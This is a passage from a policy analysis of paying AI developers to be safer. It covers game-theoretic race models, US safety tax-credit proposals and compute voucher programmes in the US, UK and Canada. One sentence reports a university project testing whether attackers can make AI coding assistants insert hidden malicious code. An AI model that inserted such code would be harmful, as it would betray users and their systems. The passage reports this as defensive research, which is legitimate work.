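Punishment can work even when it is inefficient. In a race of 100 steps, a punishment that reduces both developers' speeds by 0.75 lowers the 78 percent threshold to about 67 percent. One that stops the unsafe developer completely closes the gap between the two thresholds. A reward helps only if it adds more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's, and a net gain of 0.5 also lowers the threshold to about 67 percent. But safe developers that accept rewards and give none always do better than those that give them, so rewarders remain rare. In the range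 where safety needs support, punishment usually works at least as well as rewards, except when rewards slow the giver a lot but speed up the recipient much more.

A government subsidy would avoid two of these handicaps. The government isn't in the race, so paying a reward wouldn't slow any developer down. A subsidy could also reach a safe developer that faces an unsafe rival, while in the model that developer has nobody to reward it. With *v* = 1.5, any increase in speed of more than 0.5 would let it beat the unsafe rival and take the prize. The weak results for rewards between competitors may therefore understate what a conditional subsidy could do.

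When the risk of disaster is below the lower threshold, strong punishment suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect in the model. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the level of risk, and that punishments may be the stronger option when people know early on that the risk is high.

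That advice depends heavily on who a disaster harms. In this model it harms only the developer that took the risk, which is why an unsafe race can count as socially desirable with a 30 percent chance of disaster. If a disaster also cost outsiders ten times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33 percent to about 3 percent, and over-regulation would be a much smaller worry.

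*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a scheme in which developers choose whether to commit to safety, and only those that break a commitment face sanctions. In the model, this avoids over-regulation and, where developers would otherwise take too many risks, increases safe behaviour more than punishment alone does. A subsidy with a clawback has a similar structure, since a developer can refuse the money but risks a penalty if it accepts and then breaks the condition.

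### Safety investment in a supply chain

Tsoy's model describes a supplier and its business customers, whereas the models so far describe a contest that one developer wins. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training for its language model. It then negotiates a fee with each customer, such as a travel agency that wants a chatbot. The customers then decide how much safety training to add and, finally, how much to sell. They bear the cost of any accidents.

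In Tsoy's model, more safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The accident rate is proportional to 1/*N*ᵍ, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data and *g* measures how easily the AI model learns from it. Each firm adds data until the next item would cost more than it saves. A subsidy lowers the cost of data, so firms buy more. For example, if *g* is 0.5, a subsidy that covers 25 percent of the cost raises *N* by 21 percent and reduces accidents by about 9 percent.

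The effect of a subsidy depends on which company receives it. Each firm aims for a certain total of safety data, including what the supplier has already provided, so if the supplier does more, the firm does correspondingly less. As long as the firms are adding safety training of their own, a small subsidy to the supplier replaces some of their work and leaves the total unchanged, while a subsidy to the firms increases it. If the firms have stopped adding any, the subsidy should go to the supplier. Subsidizing the supplier also has the advantage that one round of its training serves every firm. Tsoy suggests recovering some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

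Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. An equally important assumption for subsidies is that safety data costs money but never delays the product or makes it less useful. Nobody loses a race by buying more of it, which helps explain why well-aimed subsidies always help in the model. The results are a reasonable guide to subsidies for reducing everyday chatbot errors, but a poor one to paying a frontier developer to look for dangerous capabilities before a release.

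### Safety spending without a speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, separates safety effort from speed. Three developers pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for improving its models' capabilities. Safety research gets a fixed share and customers get the rest. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all, and finishing ahead of rivals improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

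Gan does not include a subsidy but examines what happens if every developer has to spend more of its computing power on safety. A subsidy that paid for the same increase would work through the same mechanism. The last column of the table shows the result if a common rule also sets the research share at the level best for the developers as a group.

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability with coordinated pacing |
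|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When developers race, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. Safer development makes each month of delay less valuable, so the developers race faster. If they had kept their research share at 50 percent, the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent, based on interpolation between the paper's other results. The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Coordinated pacing lowers the probability to 5.8 percent with the original 5 percent safety share and to 4.1 percent with the 25 percent share, so almost all of that reduction comes from slowing down.

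Several assumptions push the results in this direction. Gan takes the 75 percent starting point from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it is a judgement. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, coordinated pacing at the original safety share reduces the probability to 3.8 percent, a much smaller improvement. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure.

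The assumptions about safety research seem more important. Giving safety research five times as much computing power makes safety knowledge grow only 1.6 times as fast, because half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has sharply diminishing returns. During the takeoff, better AI makes capability research ten times as productive for the same computing power but does not speed up safety research. Safety knowledge therefore depends mostly on how much time passes. If AI could speed up safety research too, spending on safety would achieve more and delay would achieve less.

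The developers in Gan's model also don't care about sales during the takeoff. When they put 25 percent of their computing power into safety, they put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. A real developer that needs revenue would probably keep some for customers, so the race may speed up less than the model predicts.

The coordinated alternative is also extreme, cutting capability research to well under 1 percent of computing power and stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 69. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe with the original safety share is 47 percent, only modestly better than the 53.6 percent from the larger safety share alone. The model supports the claim that safety spending achieves less when nothing limits speed, but gives less support to the claim that any politically realistic speed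 limit would do far better than a larger safety share alone.

Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, whose audits could increase safety effort but leave each developer free to choose its speed. A subsidy with a similar condition would have the same limitation. Paying one developer to slow down would not solve this either, because if one of the three adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent.

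### Agreements and conflicts

The race models do not support giving developers computing power unconditionally in the hope that they become safer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the effect of extra resources on risk depends on how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect depends on the number of competitors, and it reverses once the market is so crowded that developers race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. The two explanations are compatible, so a government would need to know about both factors before offering an unconditional subsidy.

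In Tsoy's model from the previous section, competition tends to increase safety spending because firms pay for their own accidents, so safety helps them compete. Competition tends to reduce safety spending in the race models, where a developer that spends on safety shares the benefit with its rivals and may lose the prize to them.

Han and colleagues are more optimistic than Jensen and colleagues about speeding up safe developers. In their model, safe developers take every precaution however fast they go, so speeding them up can only help the safe side of the race. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safe developers can become less safe as they grow more capable. That seems closer to the situation of frontier developers, whose safety methods have to work on each new model, and it is the reason for certifying the safety level a developer reaches after payment.

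The models also differ on how rivals react when one developer slows down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment to slower, safer development should lead competitors to slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the commercial prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to lose. Otherwise, they speed up. A subsidy that persuaded one developer to slow down could therefore be worth more or less than its effect on that developer alone suggests.

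The models also give conflicting results on progress in safety research. In Gan's model, it makes developers race faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), it makes a slower pace easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh's two developers can stop, watch each other and wait for safety research to catch up, whereas Gan's choose a constant research share and keep to it. But even in Fudenberg and Koh's model, there can still be an equilibrium in which both developers race when safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself. Subsidising safety research could therefore make restraint more likely, but would not guarantee it.

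*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models one general-purpose developer and one specialist that builds on its work, and finds that weak regulation can make the product less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to the absence of competition and bargaining in their model. A low certification threshold might conceivably also reduce safety, but neither paper tests one.

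The most consistent lesson of these models is that conditional payments are better than unconditional ones, but this relies on an observer who can tell how safe a developer is. Jensen's auditor can judge whether a spending plan will reach the threshold, Han's developers can see whether their rivals took precautions, and Tsoy's regulator makes no mistakes. Errors would make the subsidy more expensive. With the previous section's inspection rate of one in two and error rates of 10 percent, each developer in Jensen's two-player example would need a reward of 1.25 for acting safely, up from 0.5. That is more than either would earn from a race in which both were safe.

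## Tax credits for safety research

The United States has given companies a tax credit for research since 1981, and AI developers can already claim it for some of their safety work. They can also claim it for research that makes their models more powerful, so the credit gives them no reason to move staff from that research to safety. The best-known American proposals for paying AI companies would add a credit for safety research alone. This credit would be hard to limit to work that companies would not have done anyway. Congress has spent four decades trying to limit the existing research credit in this way, with little success.

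### The existing research credit

Section 41 of the tax code gives a company a credit worth 20 percent of its research spending above a base amount (*Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, PolicyRisk's copy of the law, updated in April 2026). The base amount is meant to approximate what the company would have spent without the credit. It equals the company's average sales over the previous four years multiplied by a set percentage. For older companies, this percentage is fixed at the ratio of their research spending to their sales between 1984 and 1988. For younger companies, it starts at 3 percent and gradually moves towards a ratio based on their own history.

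The base can't be less than half of the company's current research spending, whatever this formula produces. The Congressional Research Service finds that this minimum applies to 98 percent of claims under the regular method. For those companies, only half of each extra dollar of research spending qualifies for the 20 percent credit, so the credit is worth 10 percent of the extra spending.

A company can instead choose a simplified method, under which the credit is 14 percent of its qualifying research spending above half of its average for the previous three years. Suppose a developer spent $100 million in each of those years and spends $120 million this year. Half of the average is $50 million, so the credit is 14 percent of $70 million, or $9.8 million. If the developer had kept its spending at $100 million, it would still have received $7 million.

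The extra $20 million also raises the average for the next three years. Each extra dollar earns the developer 14 cents of credit now but reduces its credit by 2.3 cents in each of those years. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the net gain is a little over 8 cents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* puts the average effective rate on marginal research at 8.2 percent. It concludes that the credit is no better at targeting additional research than a flat credit on all research.

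The tax law of July 2025 left these rates alone but changed two related rules. Since 2022, companies had been required to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years. According to the National Science Foundation's *Section 174 updates*, they can again deduct the full cost at once for tax years beginning after 2024. The congressional Joint Economic Committee notes that this applies only to research done in the United States. For a profitable developer that spends $40 million, the deduction saves $8.4 million in tax either way, but if a fifth were deducted each year, that saving would be worth only about $7 million today at the same 10 percent discount rate.

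Companies can also deduct what remains of their earlier research costs over one or two years (Morgan Lewis, *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility*, 2025). This helps their cash flow but can't affect research they have already finished.

The other change makes the credit less generous. Most companies must now either subtract the credit from their research deductions or accept a smaller credit. Plante Moran's *OBBB restores expensing of domestic Section 174 R&E costs* (2025) puts the reduction at 21 percent. The two options are worth the same to a company that pays tax at 21 percent. In the example above, the $9.8 million credit falls to about $7.7 million.

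### What an AI developer can claim

The credit covers researchers' wages, supplies and rented computing time, but not equipment the company owns, so a developer with its own chips gets nothing for using them. *Federal Research Tax Credit* (Guenther, 2022) reports that wages made up 70 percent of qualifying costs in 2014. It also warns that the credit may partly raise researchers' pay instead of increasing the amount of research. That seems a real danger for AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills and training more takes years.

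Even rented computing time may not qualify. Treasury rules exclude a computer if the company claiming the credit is its "primary user", to stop companies from renting their own machines back to themselves. AI developers often reserve blocks of a cloud provider's capacity, which may make them the primary user. In June 2026 OpenAI asked the Treasury to change the rule, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) supported the request, arguing that reserving capacity is different from owning it. The same question would arise under a safety credit. A credit that covered only salaries would have done little for the OpenAI safety team that received far less computing power than the company had promised.

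Other parts of the definition also fit safety research poorly. The U.S. Code requires that a company intend to use the results in a new or improved product or process of its own. It excludes research after commercial production begins, routine testing for quality control and all research in the social sciences. All three exclusions could apply to a developer's study of how people misuse a model already on sale. If a developer pays an outside organisation for qualifying research, only 65 percent of the fee normally counts towards the credit.

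The case for subsidising safety research is that it benefits people outside the company, but eligibility for the section 41 credit depends on what the research will do for the company's own products. Guenther reports a similar complaint about the credit in general, that it steers companies towards projects whose returns they can mostly keep.

### ARI's proposal

ARI proposed its credit in March 2025. A developer would receive 25 percent of its qualifying investment in AI security research and responsible development, if that investment exceeded the previous year's. The developer would have to publish its findings, redacted where security required, and maintain a public responsible scaling policy, a safety framework describing how safeguards will tighten as models become more capable. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme with advice from other agencies,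 and it would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The proposal lists eight eligible fields:

- AI governance, including risk management
- security against attacks and unauthorised access
- safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including interpretability
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI

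Safety evaluations for dangerous capabilities have no field of their own. They might count as risk management, or an inspector might treat them as routine testing, as under section 41. But research on collaboration between people and AI could cover much ordinary product design.

The publication requirement is the strongest part of the proposal, because it lets rivals use the findings. The requirement for a scaling policy adds less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have public frameworks of this kind, as Haykel acknowledges, and several states have since passed laws on them. Unlike the original memo, Haykel's version requires developers to say what they will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but neither version makes the credit depend on whether they do it.

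Axios reported that ARI wanted Congress to include the credit in its 2025 budget package. Congress passed the package that July without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) describes many of the enacted provisions as changes to the 2017 tax law or extensions of it.

No later bill appears to have adopted ARI's credit. The AI tax credits proposed in Congress are for training employees. BillTrack50's *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026) summarises one, introduced in February 2026, that would refund 30 percent of the cost of teaching staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The American Action Forum describes another bill with a 50 percent credit for cybersecurity training.

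### The moving baseline

ARI's memo says that investments "must exceed previous year's baseline spending". This could mean that the developer receives 25 percent of only the amount above last year's spending, or 25 percent of all its spending once the total exceeds last year's.

The stricter reading offers very little incentive. A dollar spent this year earns 25 cents of credit but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which reduces next year's credit by 25 cents if the developer's spending would otherwise have been above the baseline. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the net reward is 2.3 cents. A developer that permanently raises its safety budget by a dollar a year gets 25 cents once and nothing afterwards.

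Congress has already tried something similar. According to Guenther, the original research credit of 1981 also paid 25 percent of spending above a baseline, which was the average of the previous three years. The same calculation gives a reward of about 4.3 cents per extra dollar. In 1989, after complaints that companies were raising their own baselines, Congress switched to the formula based on sales. Guenther still lists a previous-year baseline as a possible reform and says it would avoid the drawbacks of the present formulas. That is hard to accept, because a company's own decisions raise the baseline most quickly when it is last year's spending.

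The looser reading has the opposite fault, since the credit can exceed the extra spending it rewards. A developer that raises its spending from $100 million to $120 million collects 25 percent of $120 million, or $30 million, for $20 million of extra work. Raising spending to only $101 million would still earn it $25.25 million, but it gets nothing if it spends exactly $100 million again.

The table applies these rules to a developer that spent $100 million on safety research in each of the past three years, then raises its spending to $120 million a year and keeps it there. The last column gives the present value of spending one more dollar this year, at a 10 percent discount rate. The figures for section 41 ignore the 21 percent reduction.

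| Rule | Credit in first year | Credit in second year | Value of an extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of excess over last year | $5 million | 0 | 2.3 cents |
| 25% of excess over three-year average (1981 rule) | $5 million | $3.3 million | 4.3 cents |
| 25% of all spending, if above last year | $30 million | 0 | 25 cents, if the developer also beats next year's higher baseline |
| 25% of excess over a fixed $100 million | $5 million | $5 million | 25 cents |
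| Section 41, simplified method | $9.8 million | $9.3 million | 8.2 cents |

The memo's wording suggests the looser reading, since it lists the increase as a requirement for qualifying and not as part of the formula for the credit. Haykel's $40 million example, described earlier, also suggests this, since it applies the 25 percent to all of the company's spending without mentioning the previous year's. But Haykel also says the requirement ensures that the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidising existing investment. Only the stricter reading would come close to doing that, so a bill would have to specify which reading applies.

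The choice also affects whether developers would claim the credit. ARI says the credit should complement existing research incentives, but not whether a company could claim both credits for the same dollar. If it could not, a developer under the stricter reading would do better to claim the ordinary research credit instead, which is worth more than three times as much for each extra dollar spent.

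A fixed baseline avoids the problem of self-defeating increases, but it soon becomes out of date. AI is growing so quickly that a developer might spend many times its old safety budget even without the credit. The baseline could instead be a share of total research spending. For example, if the credit covered safety spending above 5 percent of a developer's research budget, an extra dollar of safety research would earn 23.75 cents, and an extra dollar of other research would reduce the credit by 1.25 cents. This would reward developers for shifting the balance from capability toward safety, which ARI says it wants, but the credit would depend even more on which research counts as safety.

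### The orphan drug model

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel take inspiration from the orphan drug credit, which has no baseline. It lets a company claim 25 percent of the cost of testing a rare-disease treatment on patients. PolicyRisk notes that the company can't also claim the ordinary research credit for the same costs, and that trials abroad count only in limited circumstances. Arbel says that hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval in the decades after Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983.

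This record is weaker evidence for a safety credit than it looks. The credit was 50 percent until Congress halved it in the 2017 tax law, so companies developed most of those drugs with a credit at twice the present rate. The Orphan Drug Act also gives the maker of an approved drug seven years of exclusive sales, which can be worth far more than a tax credit. Unlike a successful orphan drug, a safety technique that the developer has to publish may have no paying customers.

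The administration of the drug credit would also be hard to copy in practice. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is for a rare disease before the testing costs qualify, and later decides whether the drug works, so the IRS can rely on another agency's ruling on the hardest question. No agency has comparable authority to decide which AI projects count as safety research.

The research credit is one of three parts of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's full framework. Narotzki, who reviewed a draft of their article in 2025, describes a list of eligible costs that includes alignment research, tests against malicious attacks, interpretability and the training of staff in secure design. In the draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel recommended starting with broad categories of verifiable spending and refining them later, arguing that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. They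 also considered faster deductions and direct research subsidies as alternatives to a credit.

In the second part, Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 percent for businesses and individuals that buy certified AI services. The certificate would cover matters such as resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, and foreign developers could qualify too. Arbel models the credit on tax breaks for efficient appliances and vehicles, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products for the American market.

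A customer credit has the advantage of depending on the product rather than the research budget. But its cost is unrelated to the cost of making AI safe. If certified developers sold $10 billion of services a year, the credit would cost $1 billion a year, even if they had spent only $50 million to earn their certificates. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use, which would increase any risks the certificate doesn't cover.

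The third part is recapture, the tax term for clawing back credits, in this case from unsafe developers. The recovered money would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks. On its own, recapture penalises the wrong companies. If one developer has claimed $30 million for safety research over three years, another has never done any, and both release models that cause the same harm, the first repays $30 million and the second pays nothing. According to Narotzki, the draft also contained tax surcharges for preventable safety failures, which would apply to both developers. But those surcharges are penalties and would meet the political resistance that a credit is supposed to avoid.

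### Where safety research ends

Arbel notes that safety research is hard to separate from capability research, partly because scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general ability.

Training with human feedback is the hardest case for a safety tax credit. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to help with a crime and turns a raw text predictor into a product people will pay for. It plainly fits ARI's field of alignment with human values. Yet a developer would do nearly all of it without a credit, because an assistant that ignores what its users want is hard to sell. A narrower law could cover only the work on dangerous requests, but the same raters, engineers and training runs often serve both safety and commercial purposes.

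Interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers from its internal calculations, has a better claim to a tax credit than training with human feedback. Some findings may help engineers build stronger models, but much of the work has no immediate commercial use, and other developers can learn from it once it is published. A credit would therefore be more likely to fund research that companies would not otherwise do.

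In cybersecurity, a developer already has strong reason to stop rivals from stealing its model. It has less reason to defend against a foreign intelligence service, which may cost far more to keep out and may do most of its damage to other people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* includes defence against state attackers among the problems that companies are likely to neglect. But guards, locks and commercial security software are not research. Publishing the details of a new defence may also help attackers, so a security project could be well worth funding and still be hard to reconcile with ARI's publication rule.

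Reliability work is the weakest candidate because the market rewards it anyway. Section 41 already covers research to improve "reliability or quality", so a developer may get the ordinary credit for this work. The developer could also claim the larger credit under ARI's field of robustness.

These examples suggest asking who benefits from a project instead of whether its subject is safety. Unfortunately, a 25 percent credit favours the projects that benefit the developer most. If a project returns 80 cents to the developer for every dollar it costs, the credit makes it profitable. If it returns 10 cents, the developer would still lose 65 cents on the dollar and would not go ahead. Apart from work that a developer does out of conviction or for its reputation, the credit can change decisions only about projects that return between 75 cents and a dollar, which are the closest to ordinary product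 development.

A higher credit rate on a shorter list of eligible research would reach more of the neglected work. Guenther describes a mid-1990s calculation by the economist William Cox, who took the total return on research to be about twice the private return and found existing tax support far too small to close the gap. Cox also pointed out that any single rate pays too much for some projects and too little for others. This mismatch would be worse in AI safety, where eligible research ranges from reducing chatbot errors to preventing catastrophes.

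Arbel has two replies to the boundary problem. The first is that the article with Eyal-Cohen designs attestation and audit procedures to address it. The second is that companies already have so much reason to invest in capability that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputations. The second reply is right about elaborate schemes, but a developer could simply claim the credit for feedback training it was going to do anyway, which would waste public money without diverting any researchers.

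The history of section 41 suggests that a definition would not come quickly. Congress tightened the meaning of research in 1986, but according to Guenther, the IRS did not propose rules to apply the new tests until December 1998. The proposed rules required knowledge beyond what skilled professionals in the field already shared, a standard businesses called too subjective. The IRS issued final rules in December 2000, and the Treasury withdrew them about a month later. If the rules for ARI's credit took as long, the credit would expire before the IRS proposed them.

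Lawmakers can make the boundary matter less by subsidizing research done outside the developer. Section 41 already gives a flat 20 percent credit, with no baseline, for payments to energy research consortia. If Congress extended this to safety research, a developer that gave $10 million to an independent consortium would receive a $2 million credit, and would find it hard to use the payment for its own product development. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a consortium in which the government would pay for staff, companies would contribute access to models, computing credits and engineers, and universities would supply researchers. The credit could help fund a similar consortium, though research that depends on a developer's most secret models would probably still have to happen inside the company.

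### Paying for spending or for results

Even with a perfect definition of safety research, the government would be paying for effort rather than results. A developer earns the same credit for spending $10 million on a technique that works, one that fails, or one that works but is never used in a released model.

Wind power allows an unusually clear comparison between paying for investment and paying for output. From 2009, American wind-farm developers could choose between a federal grant for 30 percent of their construction costs and a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produced. In *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, the economists Joseph Aldy, Todd Gerarden and Richard Sweeney found that farms that took the grant produced about 10 percent less power than they would have under the tax credit. They attributed this to the incentives rather than to differences between the farms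 that chose each subsidy. An owner who earns a credit per unit has more reason to keep the turbines running.

The loss could easily be larger in AI safety. A wind-farm owner with a grant still loses money when a turbine breaks, because it has less electricity to sell. A developer that has collected a credit for inventing a safeguard may gain nothing further by using it, and has a reason not to use it if it slows the model down or irritates customers.

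Safety cannot be metered like a wind farm's output. If scores on safety benchmarks mostly follow general ability, a government that paid for higher scores would be paying developers to build more capable models. Payments for each year without an accident would be no better for rare catastrophes, because reckless developers would usually collect them too. Paying for success would also discourage research that might fail, even though a report that a promising safeguard does not work can keep other developers from relying on it.

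An option between the two may be more practical, in which the government pays for finished work that other people can use, such as a published evaluation method, a tool for detecting misuse or test results that outsiders have reproduced. ARI's publication requirement partly does this, but a developer could satisfy it with a paper of little substance, and the credit would still depend on what the research cost. Haykel leaves the standard for publications to the agencies that would run the scheme.

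## Compute vouchers and infrastructure aid with safety conditions

A government can give developers computing time instead of refunding part of their research costs. This helps organisations that want to do safety research but lack the chips, such as universities and young companies, which are the main recipients of today's programmes. The American, British and Canadian programmes described here don't require recipients to submit a model to a safety evaluation. Help with land, power and data centres is worth far more to frontier developers than computing time. The US government attached safety terms to such help in January 2025, but the terms lasted only six months.

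### How a voucher works

A government can allocate hours on a public supercomputer, give out credits for a commercial cloud provider or refund part of a company's cloud bill. In each case it has to choose the recipients, measure what they use and decide when the offer expires.

The British government piloted cloud credits for small and medium-sized companies in July 2026. According to *Cloud access call* (2026), it aimed to give about 20 projects up to £400,000 each, or £8 million in all. Companies had one week to apply. Assessors scored each project on its benefit to the country, its chance of a research breakthrough, the team's ability to deliver it and the difference the credits would make. If far too many companies applied, the government would filter them on two of these criteria and then draw lots.

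Time on a public supercomputer is measured in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, gives small companies 20,000 GPU hours per project, enough to keep about nine chips running for three months. Under the terms in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the hours expire after those three months. A company that has used over 90 percent of its hours before then can ask once for 10,000 more.

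Expiry dates stop recipients from hoarding compute time that others could use. But they make safety evaluations harder to schedule, because a company needs most of its testing time when a model is nearly ready, and training often runs late. UKRI does not let companies postpone a project's start once it has made an award, and it extends projects only in exceptional circumstances.

Under the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, Canada's federal innovation ministry, a company pays its cloud provider and then claims the money back, up to four times a year. An official checks each claim, and the company reports annually on its spending and technical progress. Like a tax credit, the refund is little help to a company that can't pay the bill upfront.

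A government can use these procedures to find out how much computing time a company used and what it cost, but not what the company used it for. A meter can show that a job occupied 64 chips for a week, but someone who knows the work has to judge whether the job was a safety test or an ordinary training run.

### Restricted, conditional and unconditional vouchers

A restricted voucher pays only for computing time used in safety research. A conditional voucher pays for any kind of work, but the recipient must first meet a safety requirement, such as publishing an evaluation. An unconditional voucher has neither limit.

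Unconditional vouchers may make AI safer if the recipients happen to be careful, but the race models discussed earlier give no general reason to expect this. Most of the programmes below are nevertheless unconditional, because they are meant to help national companies and universities compete.

| Programme | Award | Who can apply | Safety or ethics terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Free computing time, data and tools | Mainly US-based researchers and educators | Safety was one of several priority subjects in 2024 |
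| UK open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | UK researchers and developers | Ethics is one of four scoring criteria |
| UK Rapid Access route | 20,000 GPU hours | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Checks on research partners |
| UK start-up offer | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Start-ups with AI research in the UK | Due diligence and compliance with the law |
| UK cloud pilot | Up to £400,000 of credits | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Ability to deliver the project "safely" is part of one score |
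| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | 50% of eligible costs, or 80% with a Canadian-owned provider | Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees | None among the eligibility criteria |

### The American programme

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has come closest to offering restricted vouchers. A call for proposals in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) listed five subject areas. One was AI safety, reliability, security and privacy, and the others included cancer treatment and advanced manufacturing. Under the NAIRR Pilot's *Call Instructions* for an early round, assessors scored proposals partly on how well they fitted the call's theme. An agency can therefore direct more computing time towards safety by choosing it as the theme.

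The NAIRR Pilot is free for users, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ* describes eligible applicants as US-based researchers and educators from US institutions. The National Science Foundation now counts start-ups and small businesses among those the programme serves. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

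NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes two projects that a safety voucher might support. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code into output that still looked normal. At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Both projects produce knowledge that outsiders can use, and the universities are unlikely to use the free computing time to release a frontier model sooner.

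Much of the computing time comes from companies. UIDP, a network of universities and businesses, put the National Science Foundation's investment in the pilot at $30 million and private in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. The foundation has since awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the permanent programme. The centre will mainly coordinate resources that others provide, so its budget doesn't show how much computing time researchers will get.

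### The British programmes

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with a stronger emphasis on safety than it has now. Its largest machine is Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 chips. The grant terms in the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* list AI safety research first among the machine's purposes and rule out commercial use. Users are also expected to share useful results with the public. The terms list the Frontier Model Taskforce, later renamed the AI Safety Institute, among the public bodies that would use the machine.

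The programme now also serves companies that are developing products. Sovereign AI, a government investment fund, makes the most generous offer to start-ups, with up to a million GPU hours each. One of its six focus areas is trust and assurance. According to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, recipients undergo due diligence and must obey the law, including copyright law. The requirement to obey the law adds no new duties, but a breach might let the government withdraw the computing time quickly.

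The open access call comes closest to a conditional voucher. It is for scientific fields such as fusion energy and medical research, and applicants must explain the ethical issues their project raises and how they would manage them. But *AI open access call* (2026) has each applicant review up to five other proposals, so the ethics score depends on the judgment of other scientists who also want computing time. That may be enough for a study of battery materials, but it would be a weak check on a company training a general-purpose model.

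UK subsidy rules also limit the share of a project's costs that free computing time can cover. The limit for a small company is 70 percent for industrial research and 45 percent for experimental development, and the limits for medium-sized companies are lower. A small company that receives £450,000 of computing time for experimental development must therefore have a project costing at least £1 million and find at least £550,000 of that itself. This gives it a reason to choose a project it cares about, which for most companies will be a product.

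The awards are growing. In November 2025, UKRI offered up to 150,000 GPU hours on its Innovator route, according to Startup Mag (2025). The open access call, which took over part of that route's work, offers up to 1.4 million GPU hours, enough to run 160 chips for a year. UKRI's Gateway route offers a smaller award of up to 10,000 GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

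Any safety condition would have to suit the size and speed of the award. On the Rapid Access route, officials aim to give companies access within two weeks of their application. A thorough evaluation would take longer, and might cost more than 20,000 GPU hours are worth. Officials could instead ask for a short test plan, or for evaluation results the company had already published. The start-up offer is large enough to justify a more demanding condition.

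### Canada's two rates

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund shows how a government can use the subsidy rate to influence a company's choices. On 26 November 2026 the government added C$700 million to the fund, bringing the total to C$1 billion. The fund now refunds up to half of a company's eligible cloud costs, or up to 80 percent if the provider is Canadian-owned (Riehl, 2026, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). Applicants must have revenue or have raised a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large investment from venture capital. Their computing costs must be between C$100,000 and C$5 million.

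At these rates, a company pays 50 cents of each dollar charged by a foreign provider and 20 cents of each dollar charged by a Canadian one. The Canadian provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much, and the company would pay the same. Under the earlier rates of one half and two thirds, it could charge only one and a half times as much. The aim is to create demand for local providers, according to Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*.

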